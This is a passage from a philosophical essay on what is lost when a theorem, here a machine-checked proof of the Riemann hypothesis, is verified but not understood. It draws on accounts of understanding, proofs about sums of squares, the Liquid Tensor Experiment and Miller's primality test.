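One could accept that people detect understanding through these abilities and still doubt that understanding consists of them. Doctors once had to diagnose malaria by its fevers, which are only a symptom of the disease. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove answer that people value understanding for what it allows them to do, and would not care about a mental state that made no difference to that. This doesn't settle what understanding is, but it fits the question of what people lose when they hold only a certificate, since the supposed loss is itself a list of abilities.

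A harder problem is that "enough", "appropriate" and "context" are all open to argument. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove don't give a fixed list of abilities because they think every field needs different things from understanding. That is reasonable, but it means their account alone isn't enough to decide whether an analyst who can follow half of the Riemann proof understands it.

### Is it only more knowledge?

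Kareem Khalifa doubts that philosophers need a special theory of understanding. In the simplest version of his view, a person understands why p if and only if, for some q, the person knows that q explains p. Khalifa's *EMU Defended* analyzes this as knowing that q is true, that p is true, and that a particular link between them is the correct one. He uses this account to challenge his opponents to show what it leaves out, and does not present it as his final view. He accepts that people need reliable abilities to know anything, but holds that understanding why p takes no abilities beyond those involved in knowing a correct explanation of p.

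Newman (2013), in *EMU and inference*, imagines teaching his four-year-old daughter that air presses harder on the underside of an aeroplane's wing than on the top, and that this keeps the plane up. She knows what the words mean, believes him and can recite the explanation. When he asks how a hang-glider stays up, she stares at him. His students have forgotten most of their physics, but they know that pressure is a force and can see that the same difference in pressure holds up a hang-glider. Newman argues that the students have know-how that his daughter lacks, and that no list of known facts could capture it.

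Khalifa replies that the students simply know more. They know in more detail how the pressure difference produces lift, and that it also explains the flight of a hang-glider. In his words, "the more that one can explain, the more one understands". His reply is hard to refute because, for almost any ability a critic names, he can name a piece of knowledge that would go with it.

A puzzle by Lewis Carroll challenges the idea that knowing enough facts is always enough for understanding. In Carroll's dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not the conclusion. Achilles gets the tortoise to accept, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows from the others, but the tortoise still won't draw the conclusion. Adding more premises does not help. At some point a person has to see that the conclusion follows from the premises, and seeing this seems to be different from accepting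 another premise.

Grimm builds a view on this difference. Suppose you rely on a calculator for the fact that 207 + 86 = 293. If someone reliable adds that this is a necessary truth, you know that too, but you still don't see that the sum of those two numbers could not have been anything else. Similarly, the child in the house fire example can merely accept that batteries caused the fire, or can see how a change in the batteries would have changed what happened. For Grimm, understanding consists in seeing this, which is knowing the cause in the fuller sense. So he keeps the traditional idea that understanding is knowledge of causes, but he takes the object of this knowledge to be the way things in the world depend on one another, rather than a proposition.

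Grimm's view suits theorems for two reasons. He is willing to replace causes with dependence of any kind, such as the way a painting's beauty depends on its colours, so the view can apply to theorems even though nothing causes them to be true. He also thinks that understanding comes in degrees. Someone whose eyes water while chopping onions understands a little if they attribute this to the onions. A chemist who can name the sulphur compounds responsible understands more, and can predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect.

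Grimm expects anyone who sees how things depend on one another to be able to say what would happen if they were different, so in practice he is close to the ability accounts. A theorem could not have been false, but Delarivière and Van Kerkhove point out that one can still ask such questions in mathematics by changing the example. Someone who understands why the square root of 2 is irrational should be able to say what happens with the square root of 3. A good follow-up is to ask about the square root of 4, where the argument has to fail.

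Grimm also discusses an example of Jonathan Kvanvig's that is almost the reverse of an opaque certificate. In a room full of falsified history books, a reader happens to pick up the only accurate one and learns how superior horsemanship allowed the Comanches to dominate the southern plains in the eighteenth century. The reader could so easily have been misled that many philosophers would not call this knowledge. But the reader can answer many questions about why the Comanches dominated, and seems to understand it. The number theorist who relied on Lean was safe from being misled but couldn't answer such questions.

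### Two senses of "ability"

Sullivan accepts that understanding involves abilities, but she rejects the conclusion many philosophers draw from this, that understanding is a kind of know-how and therefore more than knowledge of facts. She thinks they have confused two senses of "ability". One is practical, like a potter's ability to centre clay on a wheel, where no number of instructional videos can replace the feel of the clay. The other is cognitive, like a detective's ability to tell honest witnesses from liars. The detective uses it to form true beliefs, and the result is ordinary knowledge of facts.

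Sullivan then argues that each ability on Hills's list is of the detective's kind. Following an explanation takes the same skill as following any testimony, giving one is answering a question, and concluding p from q is making a judgement on evidence. She argues that abilities 4 and 6, on similar cases, come with the rest, though they look like more of an obstacle, because a person who really knows something would still have got it right if conditions had been slightly different. So a homeowner who can work out that 9-volt batteries started the fire can also work out that the smaller kind in a television remote would not have.

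Morita thinks that this last step fails. Suppose Alice reads in a chemistry textbook that the ammonia molecule is polar, meaning that one side carries a slight negative charge, because it is shaped like a pyramid. Her teacher recommended the book and the reviews are good, so she knows that the shape causes the polarity. To know this, she used her ability to judge textbooks, which does not enable her to work out a molecule's polarity from its shape. If she reads that the water molecule is bent, she may not be able to conclude that water is polar too. She may also have no idea what would happen if ammonia were flat, with the nitrogen atom in the middle of a triangle of hydrogens. In Morita's terms, people use abilities they already have to know something, but they acquire new ones when they understand it.

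Xingming Hu had argued more subtly for the other side, claiming that knowing a cause already includes being able to answer some "what if" questions. A child who can't say what would have happened if she hadn't pushed her toy car does not even know that her push moved it. Morita agrees, but says that a child can answer such questions because she has the concept of a cause. Harder questions need more than that. A student may know that typhoons in the northern hemisphere turn anticlockwise because of the earth's rotation, and be able to say that they would not if the earth stood still. Morita argues that a student who really understands this will also see that the effect matters only on a very large scale, and will not expect it to govern the water running out of a bath.

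Alice is in much the same position as someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of the Lean check. That person also used real and demanding abilities, and may have worked through all four of Buzzard's questions. But these are abilities to judge formal proofs. They would have worked equally well for a theorem about knots, and they don't help anyone explain why a zero can't lie off the line. Morita seems to be right on this point, and a defender of Sullivan would have to show that trusting a source for good reasons also gives some grasp of the subject.

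Morita's reply is aimed at philosophers who say that knowledge already requires the abilities Hills lists. It does not answer Khalifa, who can say that what Alice lacks is further knowledge about molecules. Morita also admits that nobody has a clear rule for how hard a "what if" question must be before answering it counts as understanding. Sullivan leaves open whether grasping a reason differs from believing a proposition, as Grimm thinks it does.

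### The memorizer and the confident expert

Newman's daughter, who can recite why planes fly, is the easier of two test cases. On every ability account, she understands little. She can do a few of the things on Hills's list, but she can't apply the explanation to a hang-glider. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove point out that there is nothing wrong with what she can do. She succeeds at reciting a correct explanation, but she can do very little else with it. A student who has learned the proof about n² + 3n by heart is in the same position, and will get full marks in an examination that asks for exactly that proof.

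The rival views explain the case differently but rank the people's understanding in the same order. For Khalifa, the daughter has thin explanatory knowledge and the students have richer knowledge. Grimm would say that she has accepted a sentence without seeing what depends on what. He even wonders whether someone who sees none of the dependence can really believe such a sentence, or is only repeating it like a parrot.

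The expert who wrongly believes they understand a proof is a more troublesome case. An analyst might read a guide to the Riemann proof from beginning to end and find every page clear. A colleague then asks which hypothesis matters most to the argument, and how the main inequality would change if the sum had different weights. The analyst is surprised to find that they can't answer either question.

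On an ability account, the analyst understands less than they felt they did, as the questions revealed. Khalifa can agree, because he treats the "aha" feeling as a person's belief that they know an explanation, and that belief can be false. He would probably deny, though, that the analyst could know every relevant fact and still be unable to use any of it, and say that the failure reveals a missing fact. Hills could say that the analyst has all the facts but lacks the control to use them. It is difficult to think of an experiment that would decide between them, since both would expect the analyst to fail the same questions.

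Conversely, someone may be able to use a result without being able to say how. Linda Zagzebski holds that understanding something requires being aware that one understands it. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove find this too strict, because mathematicians are good at recognising proofs but notoriously bad at saying what they recognise. They would treat explaining as one ability among several, so that lacking it reduces understanding without removing it. Their view seems better than Zagzebski's, which would deny understanding to many people who are plainly good at what they do.

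### Does the dispute matter here?

These disagreements make little difference for someone who has only a certificate. On Khalifa's account, a number theorist who had only the Lean check knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true but had no explanation of why, because the check is a reason to believe the hypothesis, not the reason it holds. On Grimm's account, this number theorist was like someone trusting a calculator for a sum. Sullivan's homeowner at least had an explanation to give his daughter, that it was the batteries. By any of these standards, someone with only a certificate has less than a child who has memorized an explanation.

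Someone who has verified a result without understanding it knows that it holds but not why, and so can't do whatever requires knowing why. This describes the loss without settling what "understanding" means. Having the proof on disk doesn't supply the reason, and even a short proof that anyone can read may leave its theorem mysterious, as Avigad says of one proof about sums of two squares.

The dispute matters more for how to make up the loss, though on either view someone must first find an explanation. If Khalifa is right, a reliable author could then supply the missing understanding by writing the explanation down, provided the account was detailed enough and readers came to know what it said. If Hills is right, readers would also have to work with the explanation until they could handle cases the author never mentioned.

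## The argument, tested on one theorem

On all these accounts of understanding, someone who has only a certificate doesn't know why the result holds. It takes a further argument to show that this person also can't generalize the result, adapt it to a changed problem, spot analogous errors or tell where it stops applying. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Understanding why a result holds includes the four abilities.
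2. A certificate supplies a justified belief that the result holds.
3. Nobody can draw the four abilities from that belief alone.
4. So anyone who has only the certificate lacks the four abilities.

The ability accounts supply the first premise. The second is as reliable as the check, which is very reliable for a theorem in Lean. The third is open to doubt. It sounds obvious because the bare belief that the Riemann hypothesis is true contains nothing about theta lifts, but someone with a certificate also has a file, which they can open, change and run through the checker again. If they could gain the four abilities by doing this, the conclusion would not follow.

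A theorem with two very short proofs, one of which explains much more than the other, is a better test of the argument than the Riemann proof, which is too big to work through by hand.

### Two proofs about sums of squares

In the *Arithmetica*, the Greek mathematician Diophantus observed that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². In general, if x and y are each a sum of two squares of whole numbers, then so is xy. Avigad gives two proofs of this.

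The first uses only school algebra. Write x = a² + b² and y = c² + d², and multiply out:

xy = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

Now subtract 2abcd and add it back. The terms regroup as

xy = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

which is a sum of two squares. For 5 and 13, with a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, the formula gives 4² + 7² = 65.

Anyone can check this proof in a minute, and nobody who has checked it will doubt the theorem. But a reader may not see why anyone would think of subtracting and adding 2abcd, or why the terms then group into two squares. Avigad says that the proof leaves the result mysterious, so the proof can stand in for a certificate.

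The second proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i² = −1. Both i and −i are square roots of −1, so a correct calculation that uses only addition and multiplication stays correct if you replace i with −i everywhere. This replacement turns a number α into its conjugate, written α′. The conjugate of a product is therefore the product of the conjugates, (αβ)′ = α′β′.

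Multiplying α = a + bi by its own conjugate gives its norm:

N(α) = αα′ = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b²

So the sums of two squares are exactly the norms of Gaussian integers. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, because

N(αβ) = αβ · α′β′ = αα′ · ββ′ = N(α)N(β)

If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is again a sum of two squares.

This proof also shows where the formula in the first one comes from. The product of a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, and the minus sign comes from i² = −1. The proof also explains the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares. Replacing 3 + 2i with its conjugate 3 − 2i leaves the norm at 13 but changes the product with 2 + i from 4 + 7i to 8 − i.

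### What the norms add

Suppose someone asks whether the same thing holds for numbers of the form x² + 2y², such as 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1². A reader who has understood the second proof will look for numbers whose norm is a² + 2b², and a + b√−2 will do. The two square roots of −2 are as interchangeable as those of −1, so the rest of the proof works unchanged. Multiplying 1 + √−2 by 3 − √−2 gives 5 + 2√−2, so 3 · 11 = 33 = 5² + 2·2².

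The proof also generalizes to four squares, using the quaternions, which are numbers with four parts for which αβ and βα can differ. Conjugation reverses the order of a product, so N(αβ) = αβ · β′α′. The middle of this expression, ββ′, is an ordinary number, so it can move past α′, and the norms multiply as before. For example, 7 = 2² + 1² + 1² + 1² and 15 = 3² + 2² + 1² + 1², and multiplying the corresponding quaternions gives 105 = 2² + 7² + 6² + 4². The proof for eight squares uses the octonions. Their products can depend on where the brackets go, but not when they involve only two octonions and their conjugates, which is all the proof needs.

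The four-square formula is what generalizes here. Every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, so nobody needs a special reason to believe that 105 is one. But the usual proof of that theorem relies on the formula.

As for errors, suppose a colleague remembers the two-square formula as (ac + bd)² + (ad + bc)². For 5 and 13 it gives 8² + 7² = 113 instead of 65. Anyone who tries an example will catch the mistake, with or without understanding. Someone who knows about norms can also say what went wrong. The first plus sign would be right if i² were +1, but then the norm would be a² − b², and the correct formula would be

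(a² − b²)(c² − d²) = (ac + bd)² − (ad + bc)²

With the same four numbers, this gives 3 · 5 = 64 − 49, which is true. The colleague has mixed up two correct formulas.

The theorem fails for three squares. Both 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² are sums of three squares, but their product, 15, is not. Extending the proof would require numbers of the form a + bi + cj whose products have the same form, so ij would have to equal p + qi + rj for some real numbers p, q and r. If the usual rules about brackets hold, multiplying both sides by i gives −j on the left. On the right, the only terms in j come from r · ij, and they add up to r²j. Then r² would be −1, which is impossible for a real number. The product ij therefore needs a fourth part, and adding one leads to the quaternions.

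This explains why the method works for two squares and four but not three. It doesn't show that the theorem is false for three, since a statement can be true even when one way of proving it fails. The theorem is false for three because 15 is not a sum of three squares, even though its factors 3 and 5 both are.

The norms do seem to give a reader all four abilities, though only with help. A reader who understands the Gaussian integers still has to learn about the octonions or invent them. So the first premise is safest for cases close to the original theorem.

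The algebraic proof can also lead to further results. Replacing b with b√2 and d with d√2 in its formula immediately gives the result for x² + 2y². Leonhard Euler found the four-square formula in 1748 and Ferdinand Degen found the eight-square one in 1818, both before William Rowan Hamilton discovered the quaternions in 1843. They did it through skill with algebra, without the explanation. Adolf Hurwitz later proved, in 1898, that formulas of this kind exist only for one, two, four and eight squares.

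### What a theorem says about its own limits

Of the four abilities, the third premise is weakest on knowing where a result stops applying. A theorem states conditions that are sufficient for it to hold. Someone who knows that the two-squares theorem is true but has never seen a proof can tell that it applies to 5 and 13 and doesn't cover 3 or 6. They won't misapply it if they read it carefully.

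They can't tell that the conditions aren't necessary. Neither 3 nor 6 is a sum of two squares, but their product is, since 18 = 3² + 3². The product 3 · 7 = 21, however, is not a sum of two squares. The number theorist who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of the Lean check is in the same position with the wider families of L-functions, which Alpöge's theorems leave open.

So a proof certificate shows where a result is safe to use, but not where it fails. Sometimes a computer can find that out too. *Varieties of Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2023) describes a conjecture that Ott-Heinrich Keller made in 1930. If you fill a plane with equal square tiles, at least two must share a whole edge, and if you fill space with equal cubes, at least two must share a whole face. Keller conjectured that the same is true in every dimension. Oskar Perron proved it up to dimension 6 in 1940. Jeffrey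 Lagarias and Peter Shor showed in 1992 that it is false from dimension 10 upwards, and ten years later John Mackey lowered that to 8.

Only dimension 7 remained. Joshua Brakensiek, Marijn Heule, Mackey and David Narváez settled it with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The solver found that no assignment satisfied their formula, so Keller was right in dimension 7. Mathematicians now know that the conjecture first fails in dimension 8, but the solver's answer does not explain why.

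But the search depended on human reasoning. Other mathematicians had spent decades turning the question about cubes into one about a finite network of points, in which the solver had to rule out a certain fully connected cluster. Even then, a naive search would have been too large for the solver, so the four had to find new ways to use the network's symmetries to shrink the problem.

### Changing a proof and checking it again

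Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, two mathematicians who work with Lean, describe something close to the third premise in software. In *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023), they explain that once a proof assistant has checked a lemma's proof, it keeps "only one bit of information", namely that the proof is valid. The rest of the development can use the lemma's statement but nothing from inside its proof.

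People can still examine a formal proof. Commelin and Topaz note that a proof often establishes more than the stated result, which is why mathematicians cite "the proof of" a lemma when the lemma itself is too weak for their purpose. On paper, somebody has to reread the argument to check the stronger claim, but with a formal proof they can change the statement and see whether the old proof still compiles.

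Someone with a formal version of the algebraic proof about two squares could start by replacing "whole numbers" with "fractions". The proof would pass, because expanding brackets works the same way for both, and they would have a slightly more general theorem without understanding anything new. If they then changed the statement to numbers of the form x² + 2y², the proof would fail, since the two sides now differ by 3b²d² − 2abcd. After a few guesses they might replace bd with 2bd and find that the proof passes, having adapted the theorem without ever hearing of norms.

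If the theorem said three squares were enough, every attempt to prove it would fail, and the failures alone wouldn't show whether the theorem was false or the attempts were bad. A search through small numbers would find the counterexample 15 almost immediately.

The same difficulty arises when someone deletes a hypothesis and rechecks the proof. If the proof still passes, the hypothesis was unnecessary. If it fails, this proof used the hypothesis, but another might do without it. To show that the hypothesis is necessary, they need a counterexample to the theorem without it.

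Software can check some of this. Lean has linters, automatic checks that flag any assumption that a lemma states but its proof never uses. Other tools list everything a theorem depends on, though for the Riemann proof the list is too long for anyone to learn much from it. Rubinstein counts 1,484,729 declarations (separate definitions and lemmas) that the final theorems depend on.

Cutting the proof in a well-chosen place is more useful. Naskręcki's atlas records two such cuts, in which the hard estimate about sums over primes becomes an explicit assumption and Lean rechecks the steps that lead from it to the theorems. The checks show that this part of the argument uses nothing about theta lifts except the estimate they lead to, so a different proof of the estimate could replace the old one. This is knowledge of how the proof works, and a program can confirm it, but somebody first had to see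 where to cut.

### What it costs to probe 17 million lines

Each change to a proof means compiling at least part of it again. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that Alpöge's original archive takes 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. At that rate, deleting a hundred hypotheses one at a time would take almost three months. Lean can skip files that a change doesn't affect, so many tests would be quicker, but a change near the foundations would mean repeating most of the work. The faster checks reported on the day of the release don't help much here. Sutherland recorded that one independent kernel checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes, but an altered proof has to compile before anyone can export it.

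The rewritten proof from Sernau's team made testing much faster. Jay explains that the two lengths reported in the press belong to two editions, a compact one of 76,000 lines and a readable one of 300,000, or 477,000 with comments and blank lines. The compact edition compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine that already has a compiled copy of Mathlib. At that rate, the hundred tests would take four to eight days.

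People also tried to simplify the proof without knowing how it worked. Volunteers on a project called rh-trim wrote tools to delete everything that the final theorems don't use. By Jay's account, this removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) reports that the wider Lean community did better, cutting the archive by about a fifth in six days. The readable edition, which was 29 times shorter, then replaced it.

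After that, progress nearly stopped. In the next two days people merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the proof stayed at about 480,000 lines, and the number of declarations behind the final theorem fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, thinks the effort is stuck in a local minimum, where no small change helps and a bigger one is needed. He suggested one based on an identity from combinatorics, but admits that it doesn't shorten the current proof by itself.

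Two days is a short time, and the plateau may not have lasted, but it is roughly what we would expect if small changes can remove waste from a proof but can't produce a better idea. The big reduction fits this explanation less well. It came only five days after the release, when nobody could yet explain the main estimate, so the people involved can't have relied on a full understanding of the proof. They had Claude, and it is a separate question whether an AI system that does the simplifying thereby has the ability or gives it to its users.

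### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In an earlier case, people simplified a proof that they didn't fully understand, and did so without today's AI systems. Peter Scholze, a German mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2018, had proved a theorem with Dustin Clausen that he thought might be his most important so far. The theorem concerns "liquid vector spaces" and lets mathematicians use the methods of algebra in parts of analysis, the study of limits and continuous change. The proof was so intricate that Scholze wasn't entirely sure of it. He later wrote that he had been "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'", as Commelin and Topaz quote him.

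Commelin was interested in formalizing the proof but worried that he might spend two years on it and other mathematicians would not care, because they already trusted Scholze. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he asked Scholze to say publicly that the work was important. Scholze did so on Buzzard's blog on 5 December 2020, and the project became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

Commelin and Topaz led about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists. They worked from the top down. They stated a definition or lemma, listed the properties it had to have, and put "sorry" where the construction or proof should go. Everyone else could use those properties immediately, while somebody filled in the missing part or broke it into smaller pieces. Lean kept track of what was still missing. A contributor could therefore finish one piece without remembering, or even understanding,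 what the whole project was about.

Writing down exactly what each part had to do also made the proof simpler. Scholze's argument used an object called a Breen–Deligne resolution, and proving that it exists takes hard results in topology. The team listed the few properties the argument needed it to have. Commelin then noticed that a much simpler object, which he could write down explicitly, had all of them, so the proof no longer needed the topology.

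The team could adapt the proof in a similar way. At one point they had to replace a central definition, which covered single objects, with one that covered chains of them. Lean flagged every proof that depended on the details of the old definition, while proofs that used only its listed properties still worked.

They finished on 14 July 2022, and the project came to 90,967 lines. Commelin (2022) drafted the announcement in *blogpost*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, and thanked Scholze in it for continuous mathematical support. The next day another contributor looked through the linter's report and was pleased to find that some auxiliary lemmas had unused arguments, which may include assumptions their proofs never needed.

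This is good evidence that people can simplify and adapt a proof without fully understanding it. It is weaker evidence about what someone can do with only a certificate. The team began with a written proof and could ask its author questions. They also wrote the formal version themselves, in pieces they had chosen and named, and each of them understood the piece they were working on. Someone who opens Alpöge's original archive has none of these advantages.

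The experiment also produced new understanding. Six months into the project, Scholze wrote that he had not known why his own argument worked until the formalization made him look closely at one step. He then saw that the argument turns a problem about non-convex shapes over the real numbers into one about convex shapes over the whole numbers.

### Less power, at a higher price per use

The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. The third premise is true of someone who only believes the theorem, but a person who has a proof on disk can experiment with it, and some of those experiments yield generalizations, adaptations and limits. That person has less power than someone who understands the proof, but more than the "no power" the argument claims, and part of the loss is the extra effort that experimenting takes.

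Learning why a proof works takes time, but it makes later questions quick to answer, whereas someone who only has the certificate must test each question by experiment. If learning the explanation takes time L, and each question then takes time q instead of the longer time p needed for an experiment, learning saves time once there are more than L/(p − q) questions. For example, if it takes four hours to learn about Gaussian integers, and each question then takes one minute instead of ten, learning saves time for anyone with at least 27 questions. A person with only two or three would do better to experiment. For the Riemann proof, each experiment may take hours, which favours learning, but nobody can learn the explanation until someone has found it.

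The rest of the loss is harder to make up with more experiments, because an experiment answers a question that somebody has already thought of. Changing bd to 2bd works once someone has decided to ask about x² + 2y², but no series of small edits to the two-squares proof leads naturally to the quaternions. Euler found the four-square identity without them, but he was an exceptional mathematician.

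Experiments help least with spotting analogous errors. Rerunning the proof of one theorem gives no information about a colleague's argument for another. The certificate holder can try numerical examples, or formalize the colleague's argument and see where it breaks, as people did with Masullo's draft. That finds the error, but the work must be repeated for every new argument. Someone who knows why the original proof works might notice in a few minutes that a similar argument lacks the one thing that made the original work.

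With the compact edition of the Riemann proof, a number theorist can find out in an afternoon whether a particular lemma still compiles without one of its assumptions. To find out whether the method works for a wider family of L-functions, they would first have to state the main inequality correctly for that family. If they state it incorrectly, the checker can only reject their attempts to prove it.

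## What a certified result gives without being understood

An unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be little help to a number theorist who wants to extend its method. But many people only want to use the theorem, and for that they need to know that it is true and exactly what it states. People disagree about how much that knowledge is worth. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a paper about OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a machine-verified proof no human can read transmits "a single bit": verified or not verified. They conclude that if a graduate student can't get a new idea out of such a manuscript, its utility is "effectively zero". In 1979 the two computer scientists had argued, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof.

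The opposing view is that knowing only whether a statement is true can be very valuable if a lot depends on it, as was the case with the Riemann hypothesis.

### Theorems with an "if" in front

A conditional theorem has the form "if A, then B", where nobody has yet proved A. For more than a century, mathematicians who couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis assumed it and worked out what would follow. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture from shortly before the proof, describes how anyone could do the same in Lean by taking the formal statement of the hypothesis, writing "sorry" in place of its proof, and formalizing the results that depend on it. Once A is proved, B follows in one step of logic, even if nobody understands why A is true.

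Harald Cramér, for example, proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the gap between a prime p and the next one is at most some constant times √p · ln p. Without the hypothesis, the best established bound grows like p^0.525. The difference also matters in computer science. A rule that turns n yes-or-no votes into a yes-or-no result, and depends only on the number of yes votes, can be written as a polynomial. Computer scientists want to know how far the polynomial's degree can fall below n if the result isn't always the same. It can't fall below n when n + 1 is prime, so a bound on the gaps between primes limits the shortfall for every n. Cramér's bound limits it to a constant times √n · ln n, and since November that limit has no longer depended on an unproved hypothesis.

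A new idea in *Degree Lower Bounds for Symmetric Boolean Functions* (2026) lowers the limit further, to a constant times n^(1/3) · (ln n)^(2/3), with a proof that uses no information about prime gaps. Leaving out the constants, the limit for a trillion votes falls from about 28 million to about 91,000. The certificate immediately improved the old method's result, but nobody could have learned a different method from it.

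DeMillo and Lipton say that nobody goes through the literature removing "if" clauses, and that an interesting conditional theorem stays valid whether or not the conjecture is true. They are right about the logic, but if the Riemann hypothesis were false, nobody could learn anything about prime gaps from Cramér's theorem, which assumes it. Once a conjecture is proved, nobody has to edit the old papers, because any reader can combine the proved result with the conditional theorem.

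A proof of the hypothesis removes doubt that mattered, even though nearly every number theorist already believed it. Learning that it is true gives someone who was already 99% sure only about 0.014 bits of information, but evidence about primes can be misleading. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* gives the example of the estimate Li(x), which is never lower than the true number of primes up to 10^19, yet has been proved to be lower near 1.4 × 10^316. The remaining 1% of doubt also applied to all the conditional theorems at once, since one zero off the line would have undermined all their proofs.

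### Miller's primality test

In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could prove that it always works only by assuming a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis.

To test an odd number n, we write n − 1 as 2^k · m, where m is odd, and choose a base x that isn't divisible by n. We compute the remainder when x^m is divided by n, then square it k − 1 times, keeping only the remainder each time. One more squaring would give the remainder of x^(n−1), which is 1 if n is prime, by Fermat's little theorem. Modulo a prime, the only numbers whose square is 1 are 1 and −1, and −1 corresponds to the remainder n − 1. So if n is prime, the list of remainders either starts with 1 or contains n − 1. If it does neither, n is composite.

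The number n = 2047 is 23 × 89. Since n − 1 = 2 × 1023, the list has only one entry, x^1023. With x = 2, the remainder is 1, because 2^11 = 2048 leaves remainder 1 and 1023 is a multiple of 11. So 2047 passes, although it isn't prime. With x = 3, the remainder is 1565, which proves that 2047 is composite.

The difficulty is knowing how many bases to try. Schoof (2008) proves in *Four primality testing algorithms* that at most a quarter of the possible bases fail to expose any given composite number above 9. A composite number therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing with ten random bases. Miller wanted certainty, which is possible if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, because a number that passes with every base up to 2(ln n)² must then be prime. For a 100-digit number, that means trying up to about 106,000 bases. According to PrimePages' *Finding primes & proving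 primality*, Miller showed only that the bound grows like (ln n)². An early explicit bound was 70(ln n)², which would have required up to about 3.7 million bases for a 100-digit number, and Eric Bach later reduced the 70 to 2.

The test relies on the hypothesis to ensure that it reaches a suitable base early. Suppose n is the product of two primes, p and q, and p − 1 can be halved more often than q − 1 before the result is odd. Then any base that isn't a square modulo p will show that n is composite, unless the base is a multiple of q. In the example, 2 is a square modulo both 23 and 89, but 3 is not a square modulo 89. To limit the search for a non-square, number theorists use a function called a quadratic Dirichlet character, which is 1 at the nonzero squares modulo p, −1 at the non-squares and 0 at multiples of p. If all the nontrivial zeros of this function's L-function have real part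 1/2, the 1s and −1s have to start balancing out early, and Bach proved in 1990 that a −1 must then occur before 2(ln p)². Schoof deals with other composite numbers in a similar way.

Anyone who wants to remove Miller's "if" first has to check that the certified theorem is the one Miller's test needs. The name doesn't settle this, because PrimePages calls the assumption the "extended" Riemann hypothesis, a term other authors use for a wider statement that Alpöge has not proved. The joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities certifies only the original hypothesis, about the zeta function, which isn't enough. But Sutherland and Rubinstein each checked all five of Alpöge's final theorems, which include the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* states that theorem in words: for every Dirichlet character, every zero with real part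 strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. Schoof needs this only for quadratic characters, so the certified theorem is enough to make the guarantee for Miller's test unconditional.

The guarantee changes little in practice. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a primality test that always gives the right answer in a reasonable time and doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis. Miller's test is still faster in theory. By Schoof's analysis, with fast multiplication, its running time grows at most like the fourth power of the number of digits, compared with the twelfth power for the 2002 test. Doubling the number of digits multiplies the bound by 16 for Miller's test and by about 4,000 for the 2002 test, though Schoof expects the 2002 test's running time to grow by a factor closer to 64 in practice.

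But people who need a proof that a number is prime mostly use neither test. They use methods that have no comparable guarantee of speed but are fast in practice. Bosma and van der Hulst, in *Primality proving with cyclotomy*, worked out decades ago that Miller's test could be faster than one such method only for numbers with more than 1,950 digits.

Cryptographers need even less. The encryption system RSA requires large random primes, and software finds them by picking random numbers and testing each with a few bases. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, already gives the expected number of attempts, which is about 710 for numbers near 2^1024. Sophie Schmieg writes in *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (Key Material, 2026) that the new proof means "nothing at all" for cryptography.

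Miller's test therefore shows only that an unreadable proof can be useful. A programmer who wants a guarantee can now run the test up to Miller's bound without knowing about theta lifts, and learning about them would not help here. Describing the proof as a single bit leaves out the statement it proves, which in this case covers infinitely many L-functions. Someone who knows that statement is true can work out a reliable bound for any number.

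### Relying on proofs one has not followed

Mathematicians already use theorems this way. Schoof's proof of Miller's theorem takes only about a page, partly because it cites Bach's bound and a result by Konyagin and Pomerance about numbers with only small prime factors, and proves neither. Someone who follows every line of that page still takes two theorems on trust, as well as the generalized Riemann hypothesis. De Toffoli and Duede severely criticize the new proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, but they accept that mathematicians have to trust one another when they use tools from outside their own field.

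Someone who cites Bach could ask a specialist about the proof, but in November there were no specialists in the central estimate of the Riemann proof. This makes no difference to someone who only needs the statement, because Bach's understanding of his proof doesn't change the bound 2(ln n)². It matters if they need a slightly different bound and want to know whether the proof would give it.

### Value in use and value for its own sake

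Something has instrumental value if it helps people get something else, and intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. People might want to understand a theorem for either reason. We can separate the two by imagining an assistant that, on request, exercises all four abilities and does anything else that understanding would enable a person to do. If a mathematician with this assistant still lacks something by not understanding the proof, what they lack has intrinsic value.

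DeMillo and Lipton's complaint would mostly disappear. They value a proof as a means of teaching and discovery, with techniques that other people can use on quite different problems. So their complaint is that a whole community, rather than one person, loses the four abilities. This is a reasonable complaint about the Riemann archive as Alpöge released it, but it shows only that a certificate lacks most of the uses of a good proof, not that it has no use.

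### An oracle and a library

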